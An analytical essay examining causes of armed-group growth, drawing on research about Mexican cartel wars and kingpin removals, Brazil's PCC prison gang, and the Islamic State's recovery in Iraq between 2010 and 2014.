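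One explanation is the campaign that President Felipe Calderón began in December 2006, when he sent 6,500 federal troops to his home state of Michoacán. By 2011 about 45,000 troops were taking part. Another explanation starts in the 1990s, when opposition parties were winning state governments from the PRI.

### Wars before the crackdown

Trejo and Ley (2017) point out in *Why Did Drug Cartels Go to War in Mexico?* that cartels went to war in the 1990s, when the federal government was not running a major campaign against drugs. Until then, officials in the state attorney's office and the state judicial police had protected traffickers. New opposition governors dismissed many of these officials. Cartels that lost their protectors raised private militias to defend themselves against rivals and the new authorities. Once their own territory was safe, they could use the militias to take territory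 from other cartels.

Trejo and Ley counted murders between cartels from 1995 to 2006 and found a strong association with the spread of opposition governors. Corcoran (2017) reports in *Study Sheds New Light on Roots of Mexico Cartel Wars* that violence was 55 to 79 percent higher under these governors. Crime that was already rising could explain the association, since it may turn voters against the ruling party. But Trejo and Ley also interviewed opposition governors, who had replaced officials without meaning to start a war. In *Fighting Turf Wars* (2020), they trace the same sequence through six states, including Michoacán and Jalisco.

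These early wars were easy to overlook. Homicides in Mexico fell steadily in the 1990s while the cartels were starting to fight, according to a book review from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo. The early wars were also much smaller than the later ones. Drug violence killed more than 50,000 people between 2007 and 2012, although Mexico had fewer than 9,000 murders of all kinds in 2007. Party turnover can therefore explain why the cartels had militias and enemies by 2006, but something else must have made the killing increase so much.

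### Towns that narrowly elected the president's party

Governments do not choose at random where to crack down. If they send troops to places where killings are already rising, those places will look worse than others even if the troops make no difference. Some defenders of President Calderón's policy made this argument.

Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, avoided the problem by studying close mayoral elections. President Calderón belonged to the conservative National Action Party (PAN), and PAN mayors were more likely to ask his government for help. They also appointed the municipal police chiefs, whose officers knew a good deal about local traffickers. When a PAN candidate won or lost narrowly, luck largely determined whether the town got a mayor who would cooperate with the campaign.

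Dell's main sample has 70 municipalities that the PAN narrowly won in 2007 and 2008 and 82 that it narrowly lost. The two groups had similar incomes, populations, political histories and pre-election trends in violence. After the new mayors took office, the municipalities with a PAN mayor had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings per 100,000 inhabitants each year than the others. Drug violence rose to 5.5 times its pre-election level where the PAN had won and doubled where it had lost.

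More than 85 percent of the drug violence consisted of traffickers killing each other, and the increase was concentrated in the towns most valuable to them. Dell concludes that the crackdowns weakened whichever group controlled a town and that rivals then tried to take it. The rivals had little to fear from the courts, since fewer than 20 percent of Mexican homicides led to an arrest. In the border state of Chihuahua, the figure for 2010 was 3.6 percent. The government was pursuing people for trafficking while hardly anyone went to prison for murder, which is close to what Lessing calls unconditional repression.

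The crackdowns also moved some of the drug trade elsewhere. Dell used a map of Mexico's roads to predict which routes traffickers would take if they avoided towns with a newly elected PAN mayor. When a town gained a predicted route, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 percent, and the chance of at least one drug-related killing in a given month rose from 4.8 to 6.2 percent.

An earlier version of Dell's study was criticized for having no direct measure of what the government did. In the published version, Dell partly answers this by reporting that arrests of high-level traffickers were about twice as common after narrow PAN victories as after narrow defeats. But the comparison measures only the difference a PAN mayor made. It cannot show how much of the national increase in killings came from the campaign, since killings also doubled in towns where the PAN lost. Crackdowns elsewhere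 may have pushed some of that violence into those towns. Some may also have resulted from Colombia seizing more cocaine from 2006, which raised the drug's price and made Mexico's smuggling routes more valuable.

### What happened when a leader fell

President Calderón's government also focused on cartel leaders. In March 2009 it published a list of the 37 most wanted traffickers, and by January 2011 it had captured or killed 20 of them.

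Gabriela Calderón, Gustavo Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, measured how homicides changed after security forces removed a cartel leader. They compared municipalities where this had happened with a group of others whose homicides had followed the same trend in earlier years. They used homicides of men aged 15 to 39 as a stand-in for cartel killings. In the six months after a leader's removal, these homicides were 36.5 percent higher than in the comparison group, and homicides of everyone else were 34 percent higher.

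Neither increase was clear in the following six months, but by then homicides of people other than males aged 15 to 39 had risen by about 30 percent in neighbouring municipalities. Removing a lieutenant, who runs a cartel's business in one area, had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened, but it seemed to increase killings nearby if there was a port, an airport or a border crossing to fight over.

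The study suggests four reasons why violence might rise after a cartel loses its leader. His subordinates may fight over who succeeds him, or rivals may attack while the cartel is weak. Local cells left without a supervisor may turn to kidnapping and extortion, which would explain why people outside the drug trade die as well. The cartel may also attack the state, though clashes between cartels and the state accounted for less than a tenth of the deaths in the government's records.

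Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2015), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, also used the timing of captures and the areas where each cartel operated. They found that the effects fell mainly on working-age men, so the two studies differ on how far the violence spread to other people. Lindo and Padilla-Romo also found that the first major military operations of the drug war did not themselves increase homicides. If that is right, arresting leaders did more harm than sending in soldiers.

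Still, these captures can explain only part of Mexico's escalation. Security forces removed a leader in just 13 of the municipalities that Gabriela Calderón and colleagues studied, and a rise of about a third for six months is small next to a fourfold national increase. Dell's estimate is much larger, perhaps because a cooperative mayor affected policing for a whole term.

### Do groups die without their leaders?

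Research on insurgents and terrorists is more favourable to removing leaders. Gabriela Calderón and colleagues summarize three of the main studies. Patrick Johnston compared successful and failed attempts to remove insurgent leaders, and found that insurgencies were more likely to end, and attacks to decrease, after a success. Bryan Price followed terrorist groups over a long period and found that those that lost their leaders died out sooner. Jenna Jordan, however, concluded that removing a leader often prolongs the life of a group that would otherwise have dissolved.

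Price argues that removing a leader works when the group depends on him and cannot easily replace him, which suggests why cartels might differ from terrorist groups. A terrorist group may depend on its founder's ideas and personal authority, but most cartel members join for money, and the profits remain for anyone who can replace a fallen boss. These studies also measure different things. A cartel's collapse after losing its leader would count as a success in Price's data, even if the fight over its territory killed more people than the cartel had.

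Researchers also disagree about timing. *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, a paper on Mexican traffickers, argues that removing a leader should reduce violence at first, because it weakens the group, until the group breaks up and new ones appear. Gabriela Calderón and colleagues found the clearest increase in violence in the first six months after a leader's removal. The method of removal may matter too. An overview by the Mexico Violence Resource Project reports that killing a leader leads to more violence than arresting him.

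### How many cartels are there?

Dell counts six major trafficking organizations in Mexico at the end of 2006 and 16 by 2011, after several had split over who should lead them. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues count 150 active groups in 2020. Their list comes from newspapers and blogs about the drug trade and includes gangs that operate in a single city. More than half of the groups had no known rival. The thresholds for the two counts are too different for a comparison to show how far fragmentation went after 2011.

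Some fragments also grow large. The Jalisco Cartel New Generation emerged from the Milenio Cartel after killings, arrests and internal splits, according to InSight Crime's *Jalisco Cartel New Generation (CJNG)* (2026). From 2010 it fought another Milenio splinter, La Resistencia, and then spread across the country. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues estimate that by 2022 it had about 31,000 members, roughly twice as many as the Sinaloa Cartel, its main rival.

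### The recruitment model

Prieto-Curiel and colleagues wanted to know how cartels could keep growing while losing so many people. Their model, which they later published in *Science*, treats the size of each cartel as the result of recruits, arrests, deaths and departures. For cartel *i*, with *Cᵢ* members out of a total of *C* in all cartels:

change in *Cᵢ* = *ρCᵢ* − *ηCᵢ/C* − *θ* Σ *CᵢCⱼSᵢⱼ* − *ωCᵢ²*

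The first term, *ρCᵢ*, is recruits. A cartel with twice as many members brings in twice as many new ones.

The model assumes that the state can arrest a fixed number of cartel members each week (*η*, about 110), and that each cartel's losses depend on its share of total cartel membership. Because the number of arrests is fixed, each member's risk of arrest falls as the cartels grow.

The third term adds up the deaths in fights with every other cartel *j*. These deaths depend on the size of both cartels, and would quadruple if every cartel doubled in size. *Sᵢⱼ* is larger if the two fight in many states and smaller if cartel *i* has many allies.

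The last term, *ωCᵢ²*, covers people who leave because of internal quarrels or for other reasons. It rises faster than membership, but *ω* is so small that the term matters only for the largest cartels.

In the simplest case, a single cartel has no rivals and suffers all the arrests, so its membership changes by *ρC − η − ωC²*. The cartel can hold its size only if *ρ²* is at least *4ηω*. Because the recruitment rate is squared, a cartel that recruits 10 percent faster than this minimum can survive up to a 21 percent rise in arrests. In the model, then, the state has to increase arrests by a larger percentage than the cartel increases recruitment.

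No list of cartel members exists, so the researchers estimated membership from the cartels' losses. They assumed that cartel members made up 10 percent of people murdered or missing between 2012 and 2022 and 5 percent of people sent to prison, then chose the model parameters that best reproduced those losses week by week. They estimated that the cartels had 115,000 members in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022, which would make them together Mexico's fifth-largest employer. Varying the assumed shares gave a range of 160,000 to 185,000 for 2022.

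The table applies the study's estimates for 2021 to four policies. It covers one year and leaves out departures, which were few. The last two rows come from simple arithmetic, not the full model.

| | No change | Arrests doubled | Recruitment halved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 19,300 | 19,300 | 9,650 | 9,650 |
| Killed by other cartels | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,500 |
| Arrested | 5,700 | 11,400 | 5,700 | 11,400 |
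| Total losses | 12,200 | 17,900 | 12,200 | 17,900 |
| Change in membership | +7,100 | +1,400 | −2,550 | −8,250 |

Halving recruitment would keep 9,650 people out of the cartels, while doubling arrests would remove only another 5,700. The difference arises largely because, by the study's estimate, cartels recruit more than three times as many people as the state arrests. The table does not show which policy would be easier or cheaper to carry out.

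The full model projects that, if nothing changed, the cartels would have 26 percent more members in 2027 than in 2022, and weekly deaths would be 40 percent higher. If arrests doubled, membership would rise by 6 percent and deaths by 8 percent. If recruitment fell by half, membership would fall by 11 percent and deaths by 25 percent.

In the study's model, weekly deaths rise by 8 percent from 2022 to 2027 if arrests double, and by 40 percent without the extra arrests. Doubling arrests therefore prevents about 23 percent of the weekly deaths expected in 2027, and halving recruitment prevents about 46 percent. The statement in the study's summary that more arrests lead to a rise in homicides is easy to misread, because the rise is measured from the 2022 level.

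### What the model leaves out

In *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, the mathematician Rojas (2023) objects that a government could both reduce recruitment and uphold the rule of law. He thinks the original paper's title supported the policy Mexico's government had at the time, which was to avoid confronting the cartels.

Rojas's technical objection is more serious. Deaths and arrests show roughly how many recruits the cartels need to replace their losses, but not how many members they have. Cartels with 100,000 members that recruit 1 percent of that number take in 1,000 people, and so do cartels with 50,000 members that recruit 2 percent. Rojas argues that researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the data without further assumptions. The range of 160,000 to 185,000 reflects changes in only two of those assumptions, so the real uncertainty is much larger.

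The model also has 22,350 values for conflict between pairs of cartels. The researchers calculated them with their own formula from alliances and rivalries reported in 2020, then applied them to a whole decade in which alliances kept changing. Their test for missing information, which does not address Rojas's main point, found that adding 10 percent more cartels raised the estimated membership by only about 3 percent.

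The model also conflicts with the evidence on captured leaders. In the model, an arrest removes one person, whether a lookout or the head of the cartel, and never starts a war over his territory. People who leave a cartel disappear from the count, so the model predicts that encouraging cartels to break up would slightly reduce killings. But in Mexico, people who left one cartel have often founded another. The model is therefore a poor guide to the effects of arresting leaders, though it shows that arrests achieve little if cartels can quickly find replacements.

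### Fuel, extortion and town halls

Mexican cartels now earn money from much more than drugs. They steal fuel, which the state oil company Pemex estimates costs it $1.6 billion a year. They have also moved into the trade in avocados and limes. Dell reports that extortion of ordinary people increased substantially in the late 2000s, and that the poor were particularly likely to be victims because they had little chance of getting help from the state.

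Extortion gives cartels more reason to control local governments. A cocaine shipment may pass through a town in an hour, but someone who extorts money from its shops has to come back every month. The municipal police can tell a cartel who is entering town and warn it of federal raids. They can do the same for its rivals, which may help explain why more municipal police officers died in the drug violence than any other kind of public servant.

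Trejo and Ley (2019), in *High-Profile Criminal Violence*, found that cartels also attacked hundreds of local officials and candidates between 2007 and 2012. The cartels were trying to subdue town governments and gain control of local taxes and business, according to a summary of this research in Chicago Policy Review, *Drug Cartels, Politics, and Violence in Mexico*. An attack was 4.3 to 4.8 times as likely where the local and state authorities belonged to parties opposed to the president's. Cartels may have chosen these towns because their mayors could expect less federal protection. This does not contradict Dell's finding that PAN towns had more killings, because most of the victims there were traffickers.

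In parts of Michoacán, criminal groups took political control, as Trejo and Ley describe in Democracy Paradox's *Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley on the Political Logic of Criminal Wars* (2021). By this report's definition, these groups threatened the state because they decided who governed, though they did so town by town and mostly without trying to replace the national government. Attacks on officials have continued. In July 2026 the government arrested an alleged member of the Jalisco cartel whom it links to the murder of Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan in Michoacán.

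### The killing of El Mencho

In February 2025, the US State Department designated the Jalisco cartel a foreign terrorist organization (Lister and Correa, *Will the killing of 'El Mencho' set off turf wars and narco-terrorism across Mexico?*). The designation makes it a crime under US law to knowingly support the cartel, but it does not mean that the cartel has become an insurgency.

On 22 February 2026, Mexican forces tried to arrest the cartel's founder, Nemesio Oseguera Cervantes, known as El Mencho, in Tapalpa, Jalisco, and killed him. Cartel members responded by setting up hundreds of roadblocks in several states and attacking shops. According to Mexico's defence minister, a senior cartel commander offered them 20,000 pesos for every soldier they killed.

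Many people expected a war of succession. El Mencho's son was in an American prison, and the security analyst David Saucedo told CNN that four commanders might fight for control or negotiate. The Sinaloa Cartel had recently gone through such a war. In July 2024 one of its leaders, Ismael Zambada, ended up in American custody, and he accused a son of his old partner Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán of tricking him. By September the Zambada and Guzmán factions were fighting.

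Six months after El Mencho's death, analysts saw no comparable war inside the Jalisco cartel. Amaya and Torres, in *Desde la muerte del Mencho, el Cartel Jalisco Nueva Generación sufrió varios golpes*, quote David Mora of the International Crisis Group describing the succession as disciplined. Victoria Dittmar of InSight Crime said that regional leaders still made most of the decisions about business, alliances and violence, as they long had. Most of the cartel's recent fighting had been with security forces or with rivals such as Cárteles Unidos. Mora warned that local enemies in Zacatecas, Guanajuato and Michoacán might see the succession as a chance to drive the cartel out. Dell found the same pattern after crackdowns.

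Cera Díaz, writing for the Mexican news agency Agencia Reforma some time after July, describes more tension among the cartel's leaders. American agencies say that El Mencho's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González, now leads the cartel. Unnamed intelligence sources described disputes between him and another senior figure, Ricardo Ruiz Velasco. A third leader, Gonzalo Mendoza Gaytán, operates from Puerto Vallarta with considerable autonomy and had also seemed a likely successor.

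Both accounts can be true, because leaders can compete for years without ordering their men to shoot at each other. The evidence for the rivalry is weaker than the evidence for the absence of open fighting, which is easier to observe. Reports of the rivalry come from sources nobody can check, and Cera Díaz also writes that the surviving leaders are consolidating their power. It is also unclear whether Valencia González is in charge, and *US Names El Mencho's Successor* (Dittmar, Bonello and Asmann, 2026) suggests that the cartel may have other plans for its leadership.

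The Jalisco cartel has so far avoided the split that followed many earlier captures, which fits the idea that a group with strong regional commanders depends less on its founder. But neither article compares homicides before and after February, so killings may have risen even without a war inside the cartel. The government has also kept arresting people below the top, including Audias Flores Silva, a senior operator, in April. Dittmar thought these later arrests might be affecting the cartel more than El Mencho's death had.

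## Organization and prisons as the cause: Brazil's Primeiro Comando da Capital

Organization may have held the Jalisco cartel together after its founder's death, and some researchers think it also explains growth better than money, territory or political allies. A group with rules, discipline and a steady source of members keeps its recruits and can replace the leaders it loses, so in time it should outgrow richer rivals.

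The political scientist Paul Staniland argues that insurgents build their armies on social networks that existed before the war, such as a party or a religious movement. Strong groups have ties among their leaders, which let them act together, and ties between the leaders and local communities, which lead community members to follow orders. A group with both kinds of ties spends new money on a better army, while a loose alliance may fight over the money. The FARC, which had commanders and a peasant following before it had coca money, fits this description fairly well.

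David Skarbek's *Governance and Prison Gangs* explains how the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang, can tax drug dealers on the streets of Los Angeles. The gang has great power over inmates in the county jail, where the dealers expect to end up. Because the gang's income depends on their trade, it also has a reason to enforce their deals and settle their disputes.

The Primeiro Comando da Capital ("First Command of the Capital"), or PCC, is probably the best case for the organizational view. It began with a few prisoners in the Brazilian state of São Paulo who had neither money nor territory.

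### From Carandiru to the revolts of 2001

On 2 October 1992 military police stormed São Paulo's Carandiru prison to end a riot and killed 111 inmates. The prison held 7,000 men in space for 3,250 (The Brazilian Report, 2023). *Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) describes the riot as a protest against abuse by guards, but *Pax Monopolista and Crime* (Biderman, De Mello and colleagues, 2018) says it arguably began as a feud between prison gangs.

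The state moved some of the survivors to a harsh high-security prison in Taubaté, where prisoners founded the PCC on 31 August 1993. In its statute, the PCC told inmates to stay united so that there would never be another Carandiru. It killed its rivals in one prison after another, then banned theft, rape and unauthorized violence among inmates. It also gave food, medicine and soap to the poorest inmates and bargained with the authorities over family visits. Prisoners who had been afraid of their cellmates could see the advantage of PCC rule even if they disliked the group.

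State officials denied for years that the group existed, but they tried to break it up by moving its leaders to other prisons, some in other states. The leaders recruited inmates there who had the same complaints.

The denials became pointless in February 2001, when a PCC leader used a mobile phone to coordinate revolts in 29 prisons at once. Sixteen prisoners died. Five months later, PCC members beat the leader to death in a struggle over command.

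### Marcola's reform and the attacks of 2006

Marco Willians Herbas Camacho, known as Marcola, took over the PCC in 2002. He replaced the founders' pyramid with fixed posts that members hold in turn, and he extended open discussion to every level. He later testified that the old leaders had been killing 80 or 90 inmates a year and that his own leadership had ended once he shared out power. Marcola had a motive to say that nobody ran the organization, since he was accused of running it. But one of the founders he had deposed also testified that members used to do "exactly what we ordered" and that authority had not rotated under the founders.

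In May 2006 the state decided to move PCC leaders to a maximum-security prison. The PCC responded with riots in more than 90 prisons and attacks on police, buses and banks. *O “Mistério de São Paulo” e o Papel do PCC na redução* (Justus, Kahn and Cerqueira, 2016) counts 287 attacks in 109 cities. The city of São Paulo was at a standstill for four days, until officials met Marcola in person.

Biderman and colleagues attribute more than 150 deaths to the attacks and the police reprisals that followed. In total, 564 people died of gunshot wounds in the state between 12 and 21 May, including 59 police officers and other public employees. Some of these killings were unrelated to the PCC. Many of the other victims were probably young men whom police or death squads shot in revenge.

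São Paulo has been fairly calm since then, apart from another outbreak of violence in 2012. Lessing and Denyer Willis suspect an unspoken agreement between the authorities and the PCC.

### Running a business from a cell

In 2012 police arrested a bookkeeper and a disciplinary officer from the PCC and seized their files. A state official gave Denyer Willis a copy. The files cover about a year of the group's street-level drug trade in the interior of São Paulo state, outside Greater São Paulo.

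Members pay monthly dues and must take part in a raffle. According to Biderman and colleagues, members pay only while they are out of prison, and other criminals can buy protection without joining. The dues work as insurance, since a burglar hardly needs a protector on the street but may badly need one in prison.

The PCC also supplied drugs on credit. In the five months for which there are ledgers, it supplied 550 kilos of crack and 90 kilos of powder cocaine to about 500 dealers in 89 municipalities. It gave no dealer a local monopoly. Biderman and colleagues write that the PCC stayed out of the crack market, but crack brought in 92 percent of the revenue in these ledgers. The PCC may have had different policies in the city and the interior.

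The PCC's branch in the interior bought a hundred kilos of crack for 650,000 reais and sold it to dealers on credit for 850,000. The branch would break even if dealers failed to repay 23.5 percent of that debt. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that between 14 and 27 percent went unpaid, which would leave the branch with a result between a surplus of 81,000 reais and a loss of 29,500. They think the business was basically profitable, and dealers repaid some of the overdue money later.

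The branch recorded no profits going to an owner. Apart from wholesale drug purchases, its largest expense was about 85,000 reais a month (then $45,500), which went mostly to buses and vans that took prisoners' families to distant prisons on visiting days. It spent about 20,000 reais a month on phones, couriers and similar items. One year it spent $500 on Easter eggs for children.

### Why mild punishments work

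The PCC lent drugs to 500 people in 89 towns, which made it hard to beat up everyone who paid late. Instead, it suspended members for 15 days for a first offence. A second offence brought a 90-day suspension and 15 more days to pay, and a third brought expulsion. Of the 203 punishments in the files, the only violent one was an execution.

Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that a suspension hurts because other criminals hear about it. The PCC keeps a file on each member with his nicknames, positions and earlier punishments, and its officers elsewhere can ask for it. One imprisoned member told Lessing that newcomers report their own past offences because the local leaders can check. The system also depends on other members believing the verdicts, since a future partner would learn very little from a conviction if the trials were arbitrary. For serious offences the PCC holds trials, often by mobile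 phone, in which imprisoned leaders hear witnesses and the accused can defend himself.

Prison gives the PCC a further hold on dealers, because those who default on their debts lose its protection there. Imprisoning more dealers can therefore make them more obedient to the PCC. The most common consignment in the files, 500 grams of crack, left a dealer owing 4,250 reais. If losing protection would be as bad for him as losing 20,000 reais, and he has a one in ten chance of going to prison, default has an expected cost of 2,000 reais and he is better off keeping the money. If the chance is one in three, the expected cost is nearly 6,700 reais and he is better off paying. The 20,000 reais and the two probabilities are invented, and the example ignores the drugs he could no longer get on credit.

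The files probably make the PCC look gentler than it is. They come from one region, and the disciplinary officer may have left some violence out of his records. Elsewhere, the PCC tried a man accused of embezzlement and sentenced him to a beating. Specialists disagree about why members obey. The anthropologist Karina Biondi, who studied the PCC inside prison, stresses shared norms, while others stress fear. The PCC used killings to take control of the prisons in the 1990s, so it may not need to kill many debtors today.

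### Did the PCC lower the murder rate?

The city of São Paulo had almost 50 homicides per 100,000 inhabitants in 1999 and about 10 in 2013. During those years, the PCC spread through the city's favelas (poor informal settlements) and banned killings that its leaders had not approved. Residents told several ethnographers that the murders stopped because of this ban.

Biderman and colleagues compared crime before and after the PCC entered 510 favelas between 2005 and 2009. They dated its arrival in each favela from the first calls to a crime hotline that mentioned it, and used favelas it had not yet entered as a comparison group. Reported violent crime fell by about 11 percent after the PCC arrived, and property crime did not change. Murders were too rare for a reliable estimate.

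The dates of the PCC's arrival in these favelas are uncertain. The share with a reported PCC presence rose from 46 to 74 percent in less than two months after the attacks of May 2006. The PCC may have expanded that quickly, or callers may have started using a name they had just heard on the news. The 510 favelas had about 12 percent of the city's violent crime, so an 11 percent fall there would lower the city's total by little more than 1 percent. The PCC's full effect could be larger, because it had reached many other neighbourhoods before 2005.

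Justus and colleagues doubt that the PCC was the main cause of the fall in homicides. Homicides began to fall in 1999, before the PCC had much power on the streets, and they fell in about 500 of the state's 645 municipalities. Car theft also fell, as did murders of people unlike the usual victims of gang violence. Many killings happened on weekend nights among people who had been drinking, and a tribunal of prisoners could hardly prevent those. The researchers also measured the PCC's strength by the number of attacks in each municipality in May 2006 and found no clear link with the fall in homicides. Justus, Cerqueira and colleagues reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study (2018).

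Pantaleão (2025), in *Peace Dividends*, fairly objects that the PCC chose its targets for strategic reasons, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of its strength. He also relies on Biderman and colleagues for the claim that the PCC reduced homicides, but their data are too thin to establish it. He himself finds signs of economic growth after the PCC arrived in an area: the number of formal jobs and firms rose, and the area became brighter at night in satellite images.

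Freire's *Evaluating the Effect of Homicide Prevention Strategies in São Paulo, Brazil* credits the state government's policies with saving about 20,000 lives, based on a comparison of São Paulo with a weighted mix of other Brazilian states. But this comparison captures the effect of everything that set São Paulo apart, including the PCC's monopoly. The PCC probably reduced violence somewhat in the favelas it controlled, but there is no good evidence that it caused most of the decline in homicides.

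### Rio, Europe and the petrol stations

The PCC took its early model and its motto from the Comando Vermelho ("Red Command"), or CV, of Rio de Janeiro. Ordinary criminals founded the CV in prison in the 1970s, having learned to organize from left-wing militants whom the military dictatorship had locked up with them. CV bosses use armed men to control favelas and monopolize drug sales there, which leads to constant fighting with the police and other gangs. In October 2025 a police raid on the CV in Rio left more than 120 people dead.

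The alliance between the PCC and the Comando Vermelho (CV) collapsed in 2016, after the PCC's expansion brought it into conflict with local gangs on the CV's side. On 1 January 2017 a gang allied with the CV massacred dozens of PCC prisoners in Manaus, and the PCC took revenge in other prisons within days. The wider war killed hundreds of people.

The PCC was moving into cocaine exports in the same years. It gained influence over the border with Paraguay and worked with the 'Ndrangheta in Europe. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Beyond Brazil's 2025 Homicide Data* (2026), a repost of InSight Crime reporting, the PCC helped turn the port of Santos into a major departure point for cocaine. Individual traffickers, some of them members and some only partners, seem to do much of this business on their own account.

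In August 2025 Brazilian authorities raided hundreds of people and companies in an operation called Carbono Oculto ("Hidden Carbon"). They alleged that the PCC had used petrol stations, adulterated fuel and financial firms to launder money. Investment funds in the case held assets worth 30 billion reais, about $5.5 billion. That sum is not the PCC's yearly income, and investigators still have to prove how much of it belongs to the PCC and how much to businessmen who dealt with it.

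The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a Geneva research organization, thinks the PCC has profited from keeping a low profile. The PCC may now be becoming less discreet. In September 2025 gunmen killed Ruy Ferraz Fontes, a former head of São Paulo's civil police who had spent years investigating the group.

The United States designated the PCC a terrorist organization, effective 5 June 2026. Brazil's government objected. Its officials had argued in 2025 that the PCC is a criminal organization under Brazilian law because it seeks profit and has no political or religious cause. The PCC's 2006 attacks terrorized civilians, but the group was trying to protect its imprisoned leaders, not to replace the government.

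Estimates of the PCC's size differ because they include different people. Lessing and Denyer Willis give 29,000 for 2018, which covers only "baptized" members, who have been sworn in and accept the group's duties. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime reports more than 40,000 members in 28 countries. For 2023, The Economist gave 40,000 lifetime members and another 60,000 "contractors", who work with the PCC without belonging to it. Many of the dealers in the seized files were not members either. The rise from 29,000 to 40,000 may be real growth, or it may reflect differences between the sources.

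### Did the state do the recruiting?

Critics of Brazil's prison policy explain the PCC's growth more simply, arguing that the state supplied its recruits by imprisoning so many people. In 2016, São Paulo held more than 237,000 prisoners, or 530 per 100,000 residents, in crowded prisons with too few guards. While Mexico's cartels have to find new members outside prison, the PCC could recruit the people São Paulo's police arrested. Justus and colleagues, who doubt the PCC's effect on homicides, agree that the growing prison population made recruitment easier.

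Mass imprisonment cannot explain why the PCC, rather than its rivals, got the recruits. The United States imprisons a larger share of its people than Brazil does, yet its prison gangs are divided by race and none has comparable reach. In Brazil, intelligence officials in seven states told Lessing and Denyer Willis that no other gang keeps records the way the PCC does. A leader of a gang allied with the CV admitted that his group had trouble keeping even a list of its members.

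The PCC's rules and records do not fully explain its growth either. It already dominated São Paulo's prisons under its founders, who ruled by killing. Lessing and Denyer Willis point out that it expanded faster after Marcola's reform, but the prisons were also filling up in those years. The CV has also spread to many states, though its discipline is harsher and its records are worse.

Money is a less likely cause of the PCC's early growth, because the large profits from Europe came after the group had taken over the prisons. Money may well explain the group's current size.

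In February 2019 the authorities moved Marcola and 21 other PCC leaders into federal prisons, where giving orders is much harder. The PCC did not repeat its attacks of May 2006, and it kept growing, although a rift among its leaders became public in 2024. A group that depended on one man's commands would probably have suffered more. Meanwhile, São Paulo's police kept sending new prisoners to the jails that the PCC controls.

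## Late recognition as the cause: the Islamic State from 2010 to 2014

São Paulo's officials denied that the PCC existed during the years when it would have been easiest to break up. Many histories of insurgencies include similar delays, and some analysts treat them as a cause of growth in their own right. They argue that an armed group is easiest to stop while it is small, but that governments regularly fail to act then because the group seems least worth stopping.

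The Islamic State is the standard example of a threat recognized late. It began as al-Qaeda in Iraq, a Sunni jihadist group that fought the American occupation, and from 2006 it called itself the Islamic State of Iraq. In June 2010 the American commander in Iraq reported that most of its leaders were dead or captured. Four years later it took Mosul, the country's second-largest city.

### The losses of 2010

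The group had dominated much of Anbar, the desert province west of Baghdad, until Sunni tribes turned against it in 2006 and 2007. The United States paid the tribes' militias, known as the Awakening or Sahwa, and sent more troops.

*Foundations of the Islamic State* (Johnston, Shapiro and colleagues, 2016) analyzes more than 140 of the group's captured documents. Fewer than 22 percent of the people on its Mosul payroll in 2007 were still on it in 2009, and new recruits did not make up for the losses. By then the group had lost its strongholds around Baghdad and in Anbar, and Mosul was its last major refuge.

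In April 2010 American and Iraqi forces killed the two top leaders of the Islamic State of Iraq. Admiral Michael Mullen, the most senior American officer, said the deaths had "devastated" the group, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Assessing AQI's Resilience After April's Leadership Decapitations*. On 4 June General Ray Odierno told reporters that his forces and the Iraqis had killed or captured 34 of the group's top 42 leaders in about 90 days. Attacks and casualties were at their lowest on record, and he said that "every statistic continues to go in the right direction", as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. He did not expect security to get worse as American troops left, according to MPR News' *US general* (2010).

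Odierno said the group was trying to reorganize, but he doubted that its newly announced leaders were real people because their names were so common, the Long War Journal (2010) reported. One of them was Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, who had taken over in May and would lead the group for nine years. A document seized in 2008 had already listed him, under another alias, as the group's leader in Mosul.

### Extortion in Mosul

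The group's business in Mosul survived the loss of its leaders. A captured ledger for the surrounding province, Ninewa, recorded $4.82 million in income from late August 2008 to January 2009, or about $964,000 a month. Oil and fuel brought in 38.7 percent, extortion from contractors 37.9 percent, and plunder most of the rest. Firms working on reconstruction typically paid 10 to 20 percent of a contract's value, and one mobile-phone company seems to have paid $200,000 a month.

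Donations never exceeded 5 percent of the group's budget between 2005 and 2010, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2014), so cutting off foreign donors would have made little difference. The group's strategists had chosen not to rely on them because they had seen foreign patrons abandon other jihadists.

Abu Qaswarah, who ran the group in northern Iraq and was good with money, was killed in October 2008. The ledger shows that income from contractors fell by 43 percent that month and by November was 68 percent below its September level. But his former deputy then planned to divert government money by infiltrating the administration, and one of the group's men got a post on a council for rebuilding Mosul. Johnston and colleagues cite press reports of extortion in the province throughout 2010 and 2011.

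### Baghdad, the militias and Syria

The last American troops left Iraq in December 2011, when many people considered the Islamic State a spent force. A day later, Iraq's Shia-led government issued an arrest warrant for Tariq al-Hashimi, the Sunni vice-president. Protests spread through the Sunni provinces after police arrested a Sunni minister's bodyguards in December 2012. In April 2013, soldiers killed dozens of people at a protest camp in Hawija. The Washington Times (2013) reported that a crackdown had brought the group a surge of recruits. These events also fit the explanation based on badly designed repression.

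Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government had taken over the Sunni militias from the Americans but gave fewer of their members permanent jobs than it had promised. Meanwhile, the Islamic State was killing militiamen. In July 2010 a suicide bomber killed more than 40 of them as they waited for their wages near Baghdad. *Al-Qaeda's Offensive Against Iraq's Sahwa* (Gartenstein-Ross and Moreng, 2013) described an escalating campaign against the militias. With each killing, the group removed someone who knew the area and could recognize its members, and warned others not to help the government.

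Syria's civil war, which began in 2011, gave the group a haven across the border. Al-Baghdadi sent some of his men to fight there, and in April 2013 he claimed Syria as part of his state. Foreign volunteers could reach Syria more easily than Iraq, and most who joined the group came through Syria.

### Breaking the Walls

In July 2012 al-Baghdadi announced a campaign called "Breaking the Walls" to free imprisoned members and provoke a sectarian war by bombing Shia neighbourhoods. The Institute for the Study of War's *Al-Qaeda in Iraq Resurgent*, published in September 2013, counts 24 waves of car bombs and eight attacks on prisons over the following year.

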